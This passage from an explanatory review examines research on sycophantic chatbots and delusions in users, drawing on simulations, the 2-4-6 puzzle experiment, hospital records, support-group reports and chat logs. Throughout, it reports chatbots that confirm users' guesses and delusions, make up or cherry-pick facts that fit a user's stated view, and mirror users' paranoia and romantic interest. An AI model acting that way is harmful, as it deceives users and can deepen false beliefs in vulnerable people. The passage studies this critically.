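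| Bias against disconfirmatory evidence | Medium (g = 0.56), from few studies | Partial: also present in patients without delusions and in autistic people | Uncertain, because scoring and length vary | Mixed |
| Aberrant salience | No meta-analysis found by Samson and colleagues | Unclear | Mostly self-report, with questions that overlap with symptoms | Very large, but probably inflated by the overlap |
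| Hypermentalizing | Medium for the related habit of blaming others (g = 0.48) | Mainly persecutory delusions | Results change with the questionnaire | Small to very large, on weak evidence |
| Anthropomorphism | Hypothesis only | Probably low, since many ordinary users do it | Depends on the chatbot's design as well as the person | Hypothesis only |
| Low analytic or open-minded thinking | Less studied than in healthy people | Low: also goes with belief in false news | Hard to separate from general ability | Present: delusion-prone people believed more false headlines |

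## How could those traits change the effect of an agreeable chatbot?

In theory, a person with none of these habits can still come away from a sycophantic chatbot with a false belief. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates conversations between a chatbot and an ideal Bayesian, a user who raises or lowers her confidence by exactly the amount the evidence justifies, given what she assumes about its source. To build a simulation like this, researchers have to represent a vague idea such as gullibility as a number at a specific step, which makes it possible to work out what effect a trait would have. The simulation can't identify which people are vulnerable.

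### A perfect reasoner can still spiral

The simulated conversation concerns a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In the model they are safe, and the user starts out undecided, at 50%. Each round has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her current belief. If she is 70% confident that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 70% chance that she says so.
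2. The chatbot privately looks up two facts, such as the result of a study on autism and a news story about a child's reaction to a flu shot. Each fact has a 60% chance of pointing to the true answer and a 40% chance of pointing to the false one.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. In an impartial round, it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully. In a sycophantic round, it reports whatever will most increase the user's confidence in the opinion she has just voiced, even if that means making something up. The sycophancy rate is the probability that a round is sycophantic.
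4. The user updates her belief as if the chatbot were always impartial.

For the user, talking to the chatbot is like doing the harder beads task, with its 60:40 jars. Each reply raises or lowers her odds by a factor of 1.5. Unlike in the task, though, the chatbot often tailors its reply to match her last guess.

Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user reaches 99% confidence in the false answer within 100 rounds. This requires 12 more replies favoring the false answer than the true one. They ran 10,000 conversations at each of 11 sycophancy rates. With an impartial chatbot, catastrophic spirals were very rare. Their settings imply a rate below 0.8%, because an impartial chatbot's replies seldom favor the false answer by that margin. With a chatbot that was sycophantic in every round, half of the users spiraled. Such a chatbot's replies carry no information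 about the world, so the outcome depends on which opinion the user happens to voice early on.

Between those extremes, the rate of spiraling rose with sycophancy and was already significantly above the baseline when one reply in ten was sycophantic. At a sycophancy rate of 50%, the settings imply that about 31% of users would spiral. Chandra and colleagues cite measured rates of 50% to 70% in real models, but those come from medical and mathematical questions, and the rate in long personal conversations could be quite different.

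Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that invented facts at random, whatever the user had said. It led fewer users into a spiral than the sycophantic chatbot at every rate above zero, so made-up facts alone don't explain the result. The sycophantic chatbot does more damage because its inventions support the opinion in the user's last message, which its earlier replies have already shifted. It isn't designed to promote any other belief.

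#### Two partial remedies

Preventing the chatbot from making things up lowered the rate of spiraling, but the rate still rose with sycophancy, because a chatbot can mislead by choosing among true facts. There is a 64% chance that at least one of the two facts points to the false answer, compared with a 40% chance that a randomly chosen fact does. A user who voices the false answer therefore gets true facts that support it much more often than she should.

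The other remedy is to warn the user. In Chandra and colleagues' study, the informed user knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, but not how often the chatbot is sycophantic. She estimates that rate during the conversation while also trying to answer the original question. Far fewer informed users spiraled, but at sycophancy rates from 10% to 50% they still spiraled significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot.

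Suspicion doesn't fully protect the informed user because she can't tell which agreeing replies are flattery. If a chatbot is honest half the time, ignoring it would be a mistake, so she gives its replies some weight. In a few conversations, chance and flattery combine to favor the false answer before she works out what is happening. At sycophancy rates of 60% and above, spirals became less common again because the flattery was easier to detect. The informed user did worse with the chatbot that reported only true facts than with the one that made things up, probably because selective truth is harder to spot.

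Chandra and colleagues conclude that developers and policymakers shouldn't think of spiraling as a symptom of lazy or irrational thinking. Every user in their simulations reasoned perfectly, and some still spiraled, so good reasoning doesn't guarantee safety. But the simulations didn't test whether bad reasoning makes a difference. The simulated users did differ in what they assumed about the chatbot. Given the same chatbot, those who took it to be impartial spiraled far more often than those who suspected flattery.

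### More confident, but no closer to the truth

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, explain the same danger as a problem of biased sampling. Suppose a user has a hypothesis and asks for evidence. An honest source draws examples from the world. A sycophantic chatbot draws them from the hypothesis that the user has voiced, *h\**:

honest source: examples drawn from p(example | truth)

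sycophantic chatbot: examples drawn from p(example | *h\**)

A sycophantic chatbot picks examples that fit the user's hypothesis, so evidence for it accumulates whether or not it is true. With an honest source, evidence would accumulate for whichever hypothesis best predicts the world. The user thinks her idea has passed a series of tests, although it could not have failed any of them. She can make this mistake without any confirmation bias, simply by believing that the examples come from the world and were not chosen to fit her hypothesis.

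Batista and Griffiths also prove that the chatbot's replies leave belief in each hypothesis unchanged when averaged over all users. Suppose 100 users have evidence that makes a wrong hypothesis 70% likely and the right one 30% likely. About 70 of them voice the wrong hypothesis and about 30 the right one, and the chatbot gives each user examples that fit. If they all keep to their hypotheses, about 70 become nearly certain of the wrong one and about 30 become nearly certain of the right one. Each user is now more certain, but average belief in the wrong hypothesis is still about 70%, so the group as a whole has learned nothing.

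#### The number puzzle

They tested the idea on 557 people recruited online, using a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct, and got another sequence from a chatbot running GPT-5.1. People tend to guess something too narrow, such as "increases by 2". The sequence 8-10-12 fits both that guess and the real rule, so it doesn't show that the guess is wrong, but 2-8-14 does.

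Batista and Griffiths gave different groups differently instructed chatbots:

| Sequences the chatbot gave | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions on what to choose (default GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

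The default chatbot had no instructions to be agreeable, but its results were close to those of the chatbot told to confirm every guess. A fifth chatbot, told to praise participants but given no instructions about sequences, produced a discovery rate of 11.8%. That is no lower than the default rate, which suggests that the choice of examples did more harm than the praise.

The comparison between random sequences and the default chatbot was exploratory, but a gap of almost 24 percentage points is unlikely to be chance. Dropouts don't explain the gap. About 16% of the random-sequence group never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. Even if none of those dropouts had found the rule, the random-sequence group's discovery rate would still have been about 25%. The evidence for the smaller differences is weaker. For example, the gap between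 8.4% and 14.1% was not statistically significant.

Confidence in the default group rose by 5.4 points on average, but the changes varied widely, with a standard deviation of 22.7. If they followed a bell curve, about 40% of the group became less confident. Some of this variation is noise, but some could reflect lasting differences between people. Batista and Griffiths asked about age, gender, education and use of AI but did not measure thinking styles, so their experiment can't show whether thinking styles explain any of the variation. The task was also a low-stakes puzzle that took the typical participant about five minutes, and nobody's self-image depended on the answer.

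### Where a trait could enter

A simple calculation shows how a trait might change the outcome. All the numbers in it are invented. A user starts out 1% confident in a false idea, and the chatbot agrees with it in every reply. She treats each agreeing reply as evidence that doubles the odds:

odds after *n* replies = starting odds × 2ⁿ

She starts at odds of 1 to 99 and commits to the idea at 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, so the odds have to grow by a factor of 19 × 99 = 1,881. Ten doublings multiply the odds by 1,024 and eleven by 2,048, so she commits after 11 replies. The table changes one number at a time and lists the marker each change might represent.

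| Change to the user | Replies before she commits | Possible marker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | None |
| Starts at 10% confidence instead of 1% | 8 | Delusion-proneness, or giving absurd explanations too much credit |
| Each agreeing reply triples the odds | 7 | Jumping to conclusions, aberrant salience or anthropomorphism |
| Commits at 80% confidence | 9 | Jumping to conclusions |
| Treats agreement as uninformative | Never | Analytic or open-minded thinking |

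Jumping to conclusions appears twice because haste in the beads task could have two causes. A hasty person may be willing to decide while still fairly unsure, or may treat each bead as stronger evidence than it is. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) mentions the second possibility, that people with psychosis give new information too much weight relative to what they already believe. The number of beads drawn can't distinguish these causes, but a conversation with a chatbot might. Someone who overweights every reply should be easy to talk out of the idea again, while someone who commits early may have stopped looking for evidence.

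The other links in the table are looser. Aberrant salience could make a chance agreement feel very important. Anthropomorphism could make a reply seem like the considered opinion of someone who understands, and hypermentalizing might do the same if the user reads a purpose into the chatbot's words. The last row may have little to do with thinking style, since a user could discount the chatbot's agreement because she has read about sycophancy. Nobody has estimated these numbers for real people with and without each trait.

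The bias against disconfirmatory evidence has no effect in this example because the chatbot never disagrees. Suppose instead that every third reply disagrees and halves the odds. A user who fully counts the disagreeing replies needs 29 replies to reach 95%, while one who ignores them needs only 16. The bias would therefore matter most with a chatbot that sometimes challenges the user.

#### Faster is not the same as more sensitive

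Testing whether a trait moderates the effect of sycophancy requires comparing the same user with an impartial and a sycophantic chatbot, because a trait could make users reach a false belief sooner with either one. The next table applies Chandra and colleagues' settings to some users unlike theirs. Its rates are illustrative calculations, not results from their simulations.

| User | Accepts the false answer with an impartial chatbot | Accepts it with a chatbot that is sycophantic half the time |
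|---|---|---|
| Starts at 50%, commits at 99% | Under 1% | About 31% |
| Commits at 80% | About 20% | About 35% |
| Counts every reply twice | About 9% | About 35% |
| Starts out 77% confident in the false answer | About 3% | About 78% |
| Starts out 23% confident in the false answer | Under 1% | About 4% |

The user who commits at 80% is wrong more often than the careful user in the first row with either chatbot. But sycophancy adds only about 15 percentage points to her risk, compared with about 30 for the careful user, because she already makes so many mistakes with an impartial chatbot that sycophancy can add fewer. On this measure, a less agreeable chatbot would help the hasty user less than the careful one, whereas calling someone vulnerable to sycophancy usually implies that it would help her more.

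The user's starting belief has a much larger effect. Sycophancy adds about 75 points for someone who already leans toward the false answer and almost nothing for someone who leans away from it, because an agreeable chatbot also agrees with users who doubt the false answer. If delusion-prone people start out giving odd ideas more credence, that would be a direct way for the trait to moderate the effect of sycophancy. This is also a reason to measure participants' beliefs before the conversation, since a trait might predict the outcome only because it correlates with those beliefs.

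### When the user changes the chatbot too

In these models, the chatbot's tendency to flatter is fixed. Dohnány and colleagues argue that real conversations are more like a folie à deux, a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. In their account, the user's suspicions shape the chatbot's replies, which then strengthen those suspicions.

A simulation tested this by having two copies of GPT-4o-mini talk to each other for ten turns. One copy played a user with a set level of paranoia, whose first message was about colleagues not inviting them to lunch. The other played a chatbot with one of six personas, ranging from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. A third copy rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. Across 300 conversations, a more paranoid message from the chatbot predicted a more paranoid one from the user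 (coefficient 0.374), and the user's paranoia predicted the chatbot's slightly more strongly (0.450). Both coefficients control for how paranoid each side had already been.

This shows that the loop can arise between two language models, at least when their instructions include paranoid roles. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users reveal little about human thinking. Language models readily pick up the tone of the text they are given, and that alone could produce both coefficients. The coefficients are averages over all pairings, so they don't show whether the more paranoid simulated users were easier to influence.

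Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for the same loop in real conversations. They obtained 390,447 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots, and had a language model label whether each message endorsed a delusion. They then fitted a statistical model in which each delusional message makes later ones more likely, though this effect fades over time. The model fitted significantly better when the person and the chatbot could influence each other than when only the person could influence the chatbot. People had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while the chatbot's effect on them was weaker but lasted longer.

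The chatbot's effect on itself was the largest accumulated influence. Once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so, and this raised the log-odds of a delusional reply by 1.09 on average, compared with 0.39 or less for each of the other three pathways. This tendency is a feature of the chatbot's design, and a user's thinking style would have little to do with it.

Mehta and colleagues also estimated how much the 19 people differed. They were surprised to find that people varied less in how strongly the chatbot influenced them (a standard deviation of 0.62) than in how strongly they influenced the chatbot (2.39). But the chatbot's average influence was also much smaller, at 1.25 compared with 5.68, so the variation relative to the average was about the same. By these figures, someone one standard deviation above the average was influenced about three times as strongly as someone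 one standard deviation below it, so a trait could still make a large difference to the chatbot's effect.

That estimate is very uncertain because it comes from only 19 people, all of whom had been seriously affected. Without unaffected users for comparison, the study can't show what sets the affected ones apart. Human raters would also have rejected about a third of the language model's "delusional" labels on user messages. And because nobody assigned the chatbot's replies at random, something else, such as worsening mania, could have influenced both the user's messages and the chatbot's replies.

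### Does the design matter more than the user?

Some of this work suggests that chatbot design matters more than anything about the user. Even perfect reasoners can spiral into false beliefs, default GPT-5.1 hindered ordinary people on a simple puzzle, and chatbots perpetuate delusions from their own earlier replies. If design does matter more, developers could prevent much of the harm without knowing who is vulnerable.

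Dohnány and colleagues argue instead that the risk comes from the combination, and that neither the user's biases nor the chatbot's would produce it alone. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, give this view a mathematical form. They multiply the chatbot's tendency to echo the user by the user's love of flattery:

strength of feedback = echo × love of flattery

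The user's tendency to drift back to a settled view works against the feedback. In the simplest case, an extreme belief can sustain itself only when the feedback exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 and two users have a love of flattery of 1.2 and 1.3. With a chatbot whose echo is 0.8, the feedback is 0.96 (1.2 × 0.8) for the first user and 1.04 (1.3 × 0.8) for the second, so only the second is at risk of getting stuck. With an echo of 0.3, both are well below the threshold and the difference between them doesn't matter. Such a trait would be hard to detect in a study of a mildly agreeable chatbot, and could be decisive with a very agreeable one. Ghosh and colleagues assumed the multiplication and did not estimate it from people's behavior.

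The two views partly answer different questions. A chatbot's design can determine how many people are affected, but not which users of the same model. The simulations suggest that luck could help determine who is affected, along with traits, temporary states and exposure. At a sycophancy rate of 50%, about 31% of Chandra and colleagues' perfect reasoners would spiral, even though they start out identical to the other 69%. If real conversations are anything like this, even a flawless test of thinking habits would miss many of the people who are later affected.

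These arguments show only that a trait could matter. If a model includes a parameter for gullibility, its assumptions guarantee that gullible users fare worse. Experiments are needed to test whether real users differ enough in gullibility for this to matter, and people may handle flattery better than the naive simulated user does. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) propose in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that users who expect sycophancy discount it, which would help explain why agreeable advice did not push their 1,500 participants to extremes.

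The models also leave out much of what surrounds a real delusion, and most place the user alone with the chatbot. When the same three researchers added other people in *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026), a few well-connected people who learned the truth could correct a false belief across a whole simulated society. Social isolation might therefore matter as much as any habit of reasoning. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that accounts of this kind focus on particular beliefs, when long affirmation may change a person's whole sense of what is real. If so, a person could become seriously unwell while a single confidence rating stayed much the same.

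## Who has developed or reported such beliefs so far?

Researchers have studied affected chatbot users by surveying young adults, searching hospital records, collecting reports from a support group and reading chat logs. None of the main studies included the beads task, the story about Jenny or any other test of reasoning. They do give some idea of the diagnoses, sleep, drug use and attachments of the people affected. But each method finds some kinds of people more easily than others, and hardly any of the studies include people who used a chatbot heavily and stayed well.

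### A survey of young adults

In July 2025, Buck and Maheux recruited Americans aged 18 to 25 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They analyzed answers from 952 people, of whom 846 had used generative AI. Among these users, 241 scored at least 20 on the PQ-B, the psychosis-risk questionnaire, and 605 scored lower. People who had tried AI had much the same PQ-B scores as people who hadn't, but high scorers used it more often and in more personal ways:

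| Answer | Elevated risk | Lower risk | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses chatbots several times a day | 22.0% | 9.9% | 2.56 |
| Starts six or more conversations on a day of use | 18.0% | 9.5% | 2.10 |
| Usually spends more than 30 minutes per session | 13.3% | 10.4% | 1.32 (not significant) |
| Sees AI as a therapist | 46.5% | 22.0% | 3.08 |
| Sees AI as a friend | 50.6% | 28.9% | 2.52 |
| Sees AI as a romantic partner | 6.6% | 2.6% | 2.62 |

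An odds ratio compares two groups by how many people in each say yes for every one who says no. In the elevated-risk group, 112 people saw AI as a therapist and 129 did not, which gives odds of 0.87. In the other group, 133 did and 472 did not, which gives odds of 0.28. The odds ratio, calculated before rounding, is 3.08, but people in the elevated-risk group were about twice as likely to see AI as a therapist, not three times as likely.

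The abstract lists use for "more than 30 minutes per day" as a significant difference, but the question was about time per session, and the results show no significant difference. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.84 to 2.08, so high scorers could have twice the odds of long sessions or slightly lower odds than everyone else. This uncertainty is unfortunate because many of the published cases involve very long conversations.

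#### The questionnaire of delusion-like AI experiences

Buck and Maheux also wrote a questionnaire, the Generative AI Aberrant Thoughts and Experiences Scale (GAATES). They turned the most common themes of delusions into 16 statements about AI, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some statements describe a delusion about AI itself, such as "AI is being used to secretly monitor me specifically". In others, AI supports a belief about something else, as in "AI provides me facts about how others are working to harm me". Seventeen percent of the elevated-risk group agreed with that statement, compared with 3.1% of the rest.

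The elevated-risk group averaged 36.2 points out of 80, and the lower-risk group 26.4. That is a large difference by the usual standards, but 36.2 points over 16 statements is only 2.3 out of 5 per statement, so even the elevated-risk group, on average, disagreed more than they agreed. Agreeing with some of the statements is also a doubtful sign of delusion. People in both groups agreed most often with the statement that AI systems are "an attempt by powerful people to control the world", which many people might say as a political opinion.

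Scores on the GAATES and the PQ-B correlated at 0.40 across all users, but at only 0.28 within the elevated-risk group and 0.11 within the lower-risk group. The two scores therefore share 16%, 8% and 1% of their variation, respectively. Some of the drop occurs because splitting users by PQ-B score narrows the range of scores in each group, which weakens the correlation. Still, for the 72% of users below the cutoff, PQ-B scores predict almost nothing about who reports delusion-like experiences with AI.

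Even the 0.40 is hard to interpret because the two questionnaires overlap in content. No GAATES statement covers whether the person held the belief before using a chatbot or holds it more firmly now, so a high score doesn't establish that a chatbot reinforced a belief.

### Patients in hospital records

Bergson and colleagues searched notes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, written between December 2022 and April 2026, for words related to AI. From 215,712 patients who had received mental health care, they kept those with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and read the matching notes by hand. This left 73 patients. In 28 of them, chatbot use had apparently made the psychosis worse. Another 17 had used chatbots harmlessly, for instance to look up recipes. The other 28 had delusions involving AI but no recorded chatbot use.

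Of the patients with apparent chatbot-related worsening, 61% were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of patients whose chatbot use was harmless and 29% of those who only had delusions about AI. The harmless-use group is the more useful comparison because its members were also psychotic patients who used chatbots. Their median age was similar, at 29 compared with 27.5 for the patients who worsened, so youth doesn't explain the difference.

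In Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, said that when psychosis begins, people have odd and confusing experiences and are "hungry for answers", which they can get from a chatbot at any time. This fits the idea that delusions begin as explanations for aberrant salience, but nobody measured aberrant salience in these patients. The difference could also come from what clinicians ask. A clinician meeting a newly psychotic patient will ask the family what has changed in the past few weeks, and the family may mention the chatbot. The clinician has less reason to ask this about someone who has had schizophrenia for 15 years.

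A first psychotic episode was also not always a patient's first contact with psychiatry. Of the 28 patients, 25 had a history of psychiatric medication and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital before. The three groups did not differ significantly on either measure, but with so few patients, only a very large difference would have been significant.

#### Danish records

Psychiatrists in Denmark did a similar search. *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, by Søren Dinesen Østergaard and two colleagues, describes 38 psychiatric patients whose chatbot use may have harmed them, most commonly by worsening or consolidating delusions. According to Petrova's *AI and mental health* (2026), the researchers searched more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings suggested by ChatGPT. They found these words in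 the notes of 126 patients. Eleven of the 38 had worsening delusions. Others had asked about methods of self-harm or had used a chatbot to count calories obsessively.

Thirty-two patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed helpful, such as learning about their symptoms or having company when lonely, which suggests that chatbots aren't bad for everyone with a psychiatric illness. Comparing these patients with the 11 whose delusions worsened might show what protected the first group, but the published accounts don't include such a comparison.

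#### How many cases do the records miss?

A case appears in these records only if the person gets psychiatric care and mentions the chatbot, and a clinician records it in words that the search finds. Danish clinicians don't routinely ask about chatbots, and Østergaard describes the 38 patients as "the tip of the iceberg". Aarhus University's *New research* reports a clear rise over time in notes about potentially harmful use, which could reflect more harm, more chatbot users or more clinicians who think to ask.

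The Vanderbilt count may also be too low. More than 100 therapists and psychiatrists described their experiences to The New York Times. One of them, a Vanderbilt psychologist, had seen seven patients in one year whose delusions escalated after long conversations with AI, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*. The records search found 28 such patients across the medical center in more than three years, or about eight a year. Either that psychologist saw most of the center's cases or many cases were missing from the notes.

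John Torous, however, told Harvard that he had expected a wave of such patients after reading the news, but it never came. Some of the recorded cases could also be mistaken, since Bergson and colleagues had to judge from notes whether a chatbot had made someone worse, using categories that nobody has clinically validated.

Bergson and colleagues calculate a rate of 0.013% and say that it converges with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The two figures measure different things. The 0.013% is a share of everyone who received mental health care, including people who never used a chatbot, while OpenAI's estimate includes people whose illness may be unrelated to ChatGPT.

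For predicting who is affected, undercounting some groups more than others is a bigger problem than undercounting everyone equally. If clinicians ask 25-year-olds about chatbots more often than they ask 60-year-olds, youth will look like a risk factor even if it isn't one.

### People who came forward

The earliest evidence came from the press. An early version of Hamilton Morrin's review of media reports covered 17 cases, and the review later appeared in The Lancet Psychiatry. Morrin writes, in a passage quoted by Slashdot, that AI might amplify delusions "particularly in users already vulnerable to psychosis". Press reports are weak evidence for this plausible claim, because journalists pick striking stories and can't take a psychiatric history. Pierre and colleagues point out that someone described in the news as previously well may have had an undiagnosed illness that only a careful clinical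 interview would reveal.

#### A support group's 185 reports

In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analyzed 185 reports sent to the Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe AI has harmed them or someone close to them. The reports date from August 2025 to February 2026. Ninety-five came from the affected people themselves and 90 from relatives, partners and others who knew them. Clinicians working in pairs judged that 102 of the reports clearly described delusions. They initially agreed about delusions in only 71% of reports, partly because many accounts were brief and didn't say how firmly the person held the belief.

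The most common theme among the 102 was that the AI was conscious, which appeared in 46%. Grandiose beliefs were present in 57% and persecutory ones in 34%. Across all 185 reports, the clinicians also noted possible risk factors:

| Feature | Share of 185 reports |
|---|---|
| Social isolation | 56.8% |
| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 32.4% |
| Intensive chatbot use | 22.7% |
| Loss of sleep | 15.7% |
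| Earlier psychotic disorder | 5.9% |

The table shows no psychiatric history for two thirds of the affected people, but that share is probably too high because the form for relatives and friends had no question about earlier diagnoses. Only 8.9% of relatives and friends volunteered one, compared with 54.7% of the people who wrote about themselves. The higher figure is probably closer to the truth.

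The figure for isolation has the opposite problem. The form for relatives and friends had a direct question about whether the person had withdrawn from real-world relationships, and their reports mentioned isolation more often than first-hand ones did, by 54 percentage points (about 84% against 31%). The form had no question about sleep or hours of use, so the percentages for those are probably too low. Morrin and colleagues warn against assuming that something didn't happen just because a report doesn't mention it.

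#### Nineteen sets of chat logs

Chat logs avoid some of these problems because they preserve what people typed. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Mehta and colleagues apparently used messages from the same 19 people in their model of mutual influence. Moore's team described 28 kinds of message and had a language model identify the messages that fit each description. In a sample the researchers also labeled by hand, the language model matched their majority label 78% of the time.

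All 19 people treated the chatbot as a person at some point, and all expressed friendship or romantic interest. About half discussed a far-fetched scientific theory of their own, such as one about faster-than-light travel. The language model classified 15.5% of the users' messages as showing delusional thinking.

All 19 users in Moore and colleagues' study showed attachment to the chatbot, but this doesn't establish attachment as a risk factor, because the study had no unaffected users for comparison and the researchers excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions. In Buck and Maheux's survey, 35% of ordinary young users considered an AI system a friend. Attachment may well be more common than that among affected people, but the two figures aren't comparable. The 19 users exchanged an average of about 20,600 messages each, and a single affectionate message was enough to count as attachment.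 With that many messages and an imperfect labeler, many heavy users without delusions might qualify too. Moore and colleagues also give inconsistent totals for romantic interest, 19 people in one place and 15 in another.

The logs also contain little information about who these people were. Only four gave their age and sex, and the researchers had no diagnoses for any of them. Some of the logs came through the Human Line Project, and some of the participants had already appeared in news stories. The same person could therefore be counted in newspaper cases, support-group reports and chat logs, so there may be fewer people behind the evidence from those who came forward than it seems.

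### Vulnerability in 1.5 million conversations

Company data can avoid the problem of who comes forward, because it includes every user. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Claude models to rate 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in about a week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. One rating, "reality distortion potential", measured how far a conversation could lead the user to false beliefs, and was severe in 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300. A conversation could be rated severe if, for example, Claude had confirmed a delusion. In 0.048% of conversations, there were signs that the user's view of reality had become distorted, such as the user acting on a false belief.

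The models also rated each user's vulnerability, and the rating was severe in about one conversation in 300. Conversations with more vulnerable users more often had the potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. Where that potential was at least moderate, signs of actual distortion were also more common among more vulnerable users.

Sharma and colleagues rate vulnerability by a person's present circumstances, such as acute distress, a major life disruption, isolation or a mental health crisis. A level-headed person whose marriage had just ended could count as moderately vulnerable, while a contented person with high schizotypy would count as not vulnerable. Because the rating doesn't measure how a person reasons when life is going well, it doesn't supply the link between user traits and outcome that the smaller studies lack.

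The two ratings aren't independent either, because the same model made both from the same conversation. If a woman tells Claude that her neighbors are stalking her, the rating model has grounds to rate her as vulnerable. Her claim is also a possible delusion that Claude could confirm, which a question about a spreadsheet is not. Subject matter could also link the two ratings. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with fewer than 1% of those about software, where people seldom have reason to mention a personal crisis.

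For privacy reasons, the researchers could only analyze each conversation on its own, so they couldn't tell whether a hundred worrying conversations came from a hundred people or from one, or what happened to anyone afterward.

### Sleep, mania and drugs

The case reports suggest that temporary states matter a great deal. Pierre and colleagues' patient, the woman whose brother had died, was short of sleep and on a prescribed stimulant before both of her episodes. When she was first admitted, she had the rapid speech and racing ideas typical of mania, and her doctors thought bipolar disorder was possible. Shah and Morrin's patient was manic after drug use and almost no sleep. *Machine madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) describes a third patient, who had AI-related psychosis together with drug-induced psychosis.

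Three case reports can't establish how common drug use is among affected people, because doctors choose which patients to write about. At Vanderbilt, only one of the 28 affected patients had a primary diagnosis of substance-induced psychosis. Drugs could have contributed to other cases, but they are unlikely to be the only cause.

Mania has somewhat better support. Seven of the 28 Vanderbilt patients had bipolar disorder with psychotic features, compared with three of the 17 whose chatbot use was harmless and three of the 28 with delusions about AI but no recorded use. The differences amount to a few patients. But mania keeps people awake, makes them talkative and gives them grandiose ideas, so a manic person might easily spend all night telling a chatbot about a discovery. Morrin and colleagues suggest that grandiose beliefs were more common than persecutory ones in their reports because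 chatbots flatter people. Unrecognized mania in some of those people could also make grandiose beliefs more common.

Evidence on family history is even more limited. Pierre and colleagues' patient had relatives with anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder but none with recorded psychosis, and Shah and Morrin's patient had no known family history of mental illness. Bergson and colleagues' comparison of the three groups doesn't include family history. Family history is an established risk factor for psychosis in general, so the lack of evidence here probably reflects the data researchers had available rather than its importance.

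Many people lose a night's sleep or take a stimulant and talk to ChatGPT without becoming psychotic. Traits might help explain why some people become psychotic and others don't, and a study that measured both traits and these temporary states could test this.

### Loneliness, attachment and hours of use

Loneliness is the most popular explanation after mental illness, and several findings support it. Companionship was the most common reason for chatbot use in the Human Line reports, though it applied to only 20% of them. In Buck and Maheux's survey, using chatbots for emotional support correlated more strongly with psychosis risk (r = 0.33) than any other motive, including getting tasks done (0.15) and learning things (0.14). But the survey didn't measure loneliness, and people with more distress of any kind have more reason to seek support.

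Selection bias could exaggerate the role of loneliness. Suppose that half of all chatbot users are lonely and that loneliness has no effect on who becomes deluded. Then half of the deluded users will also be lonely. If the lonely ones are three times as likely to find a support group and write to it, three quarters of the group's reports will come from lonely people. A researcher who compared the people in those reports with ordinary users would find a strong relationship between loneliness and delusion, even though none exists.

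It is just as uncertain whether isolation contributes to the episodes or results from them. Morrin and colleagues counted it as a consequence, not as a trait that people started with. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a paper on testing chatbots for mental health risks, describes some users drifting into delusions over days or weeks, and notes that compulsive use, poor sleep and withdrawal from other people may come first. These signs could be good warnings even if they were symptoms of an illness that had already begun.

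Attachment to the chatbot may be more informative than loneliness, since it concerns the relationship in which the belief develops. In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, a viewpoint without new data, Treuer and Incze (2026) propose that this attachment can work like a behavioral addiction and interact with an existing vulnerability to psychosis. Among the conditions that Sharma and colleagues rated, attachment and treating the AI as an authority were most strongly associated with signs of actual distortion, ahead of vulnerability and dependence on the AI. Based on their single case, Pierre and colleagues had independently suggested a similar factor, listing "deification", or regarding a chatbot as a superhuman intelligence, as a possible warning sign.

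Attachment and deference to a chatbot could be consequences of false beliefs as well as causes. A man who comes to believe that his chatbot is a conscious being with a message for him will naturally become attached to it and defer to it. Moore and colleagues found that when a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages. The chatbot therefore partly causes the attachment that a researcher measures at the end of such a conversation, so that attachment isn't a fixed trait the user had beforehand.

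The affected people in these studies used chatbots a lot, but that is partly how researchers found them. Someone who had sent only a few hundred messages would be less likely to suspect a chatbot was the cause. In the Human Line reports that gave a figure, the median length of chatbot use was 12 months and the median length of symptoms was four months, so the use mostly seems to have come first. But about 900 million people use ChatGPT each week, so a year of chatbot use now comes before a great many illnesses that it didn't cause.

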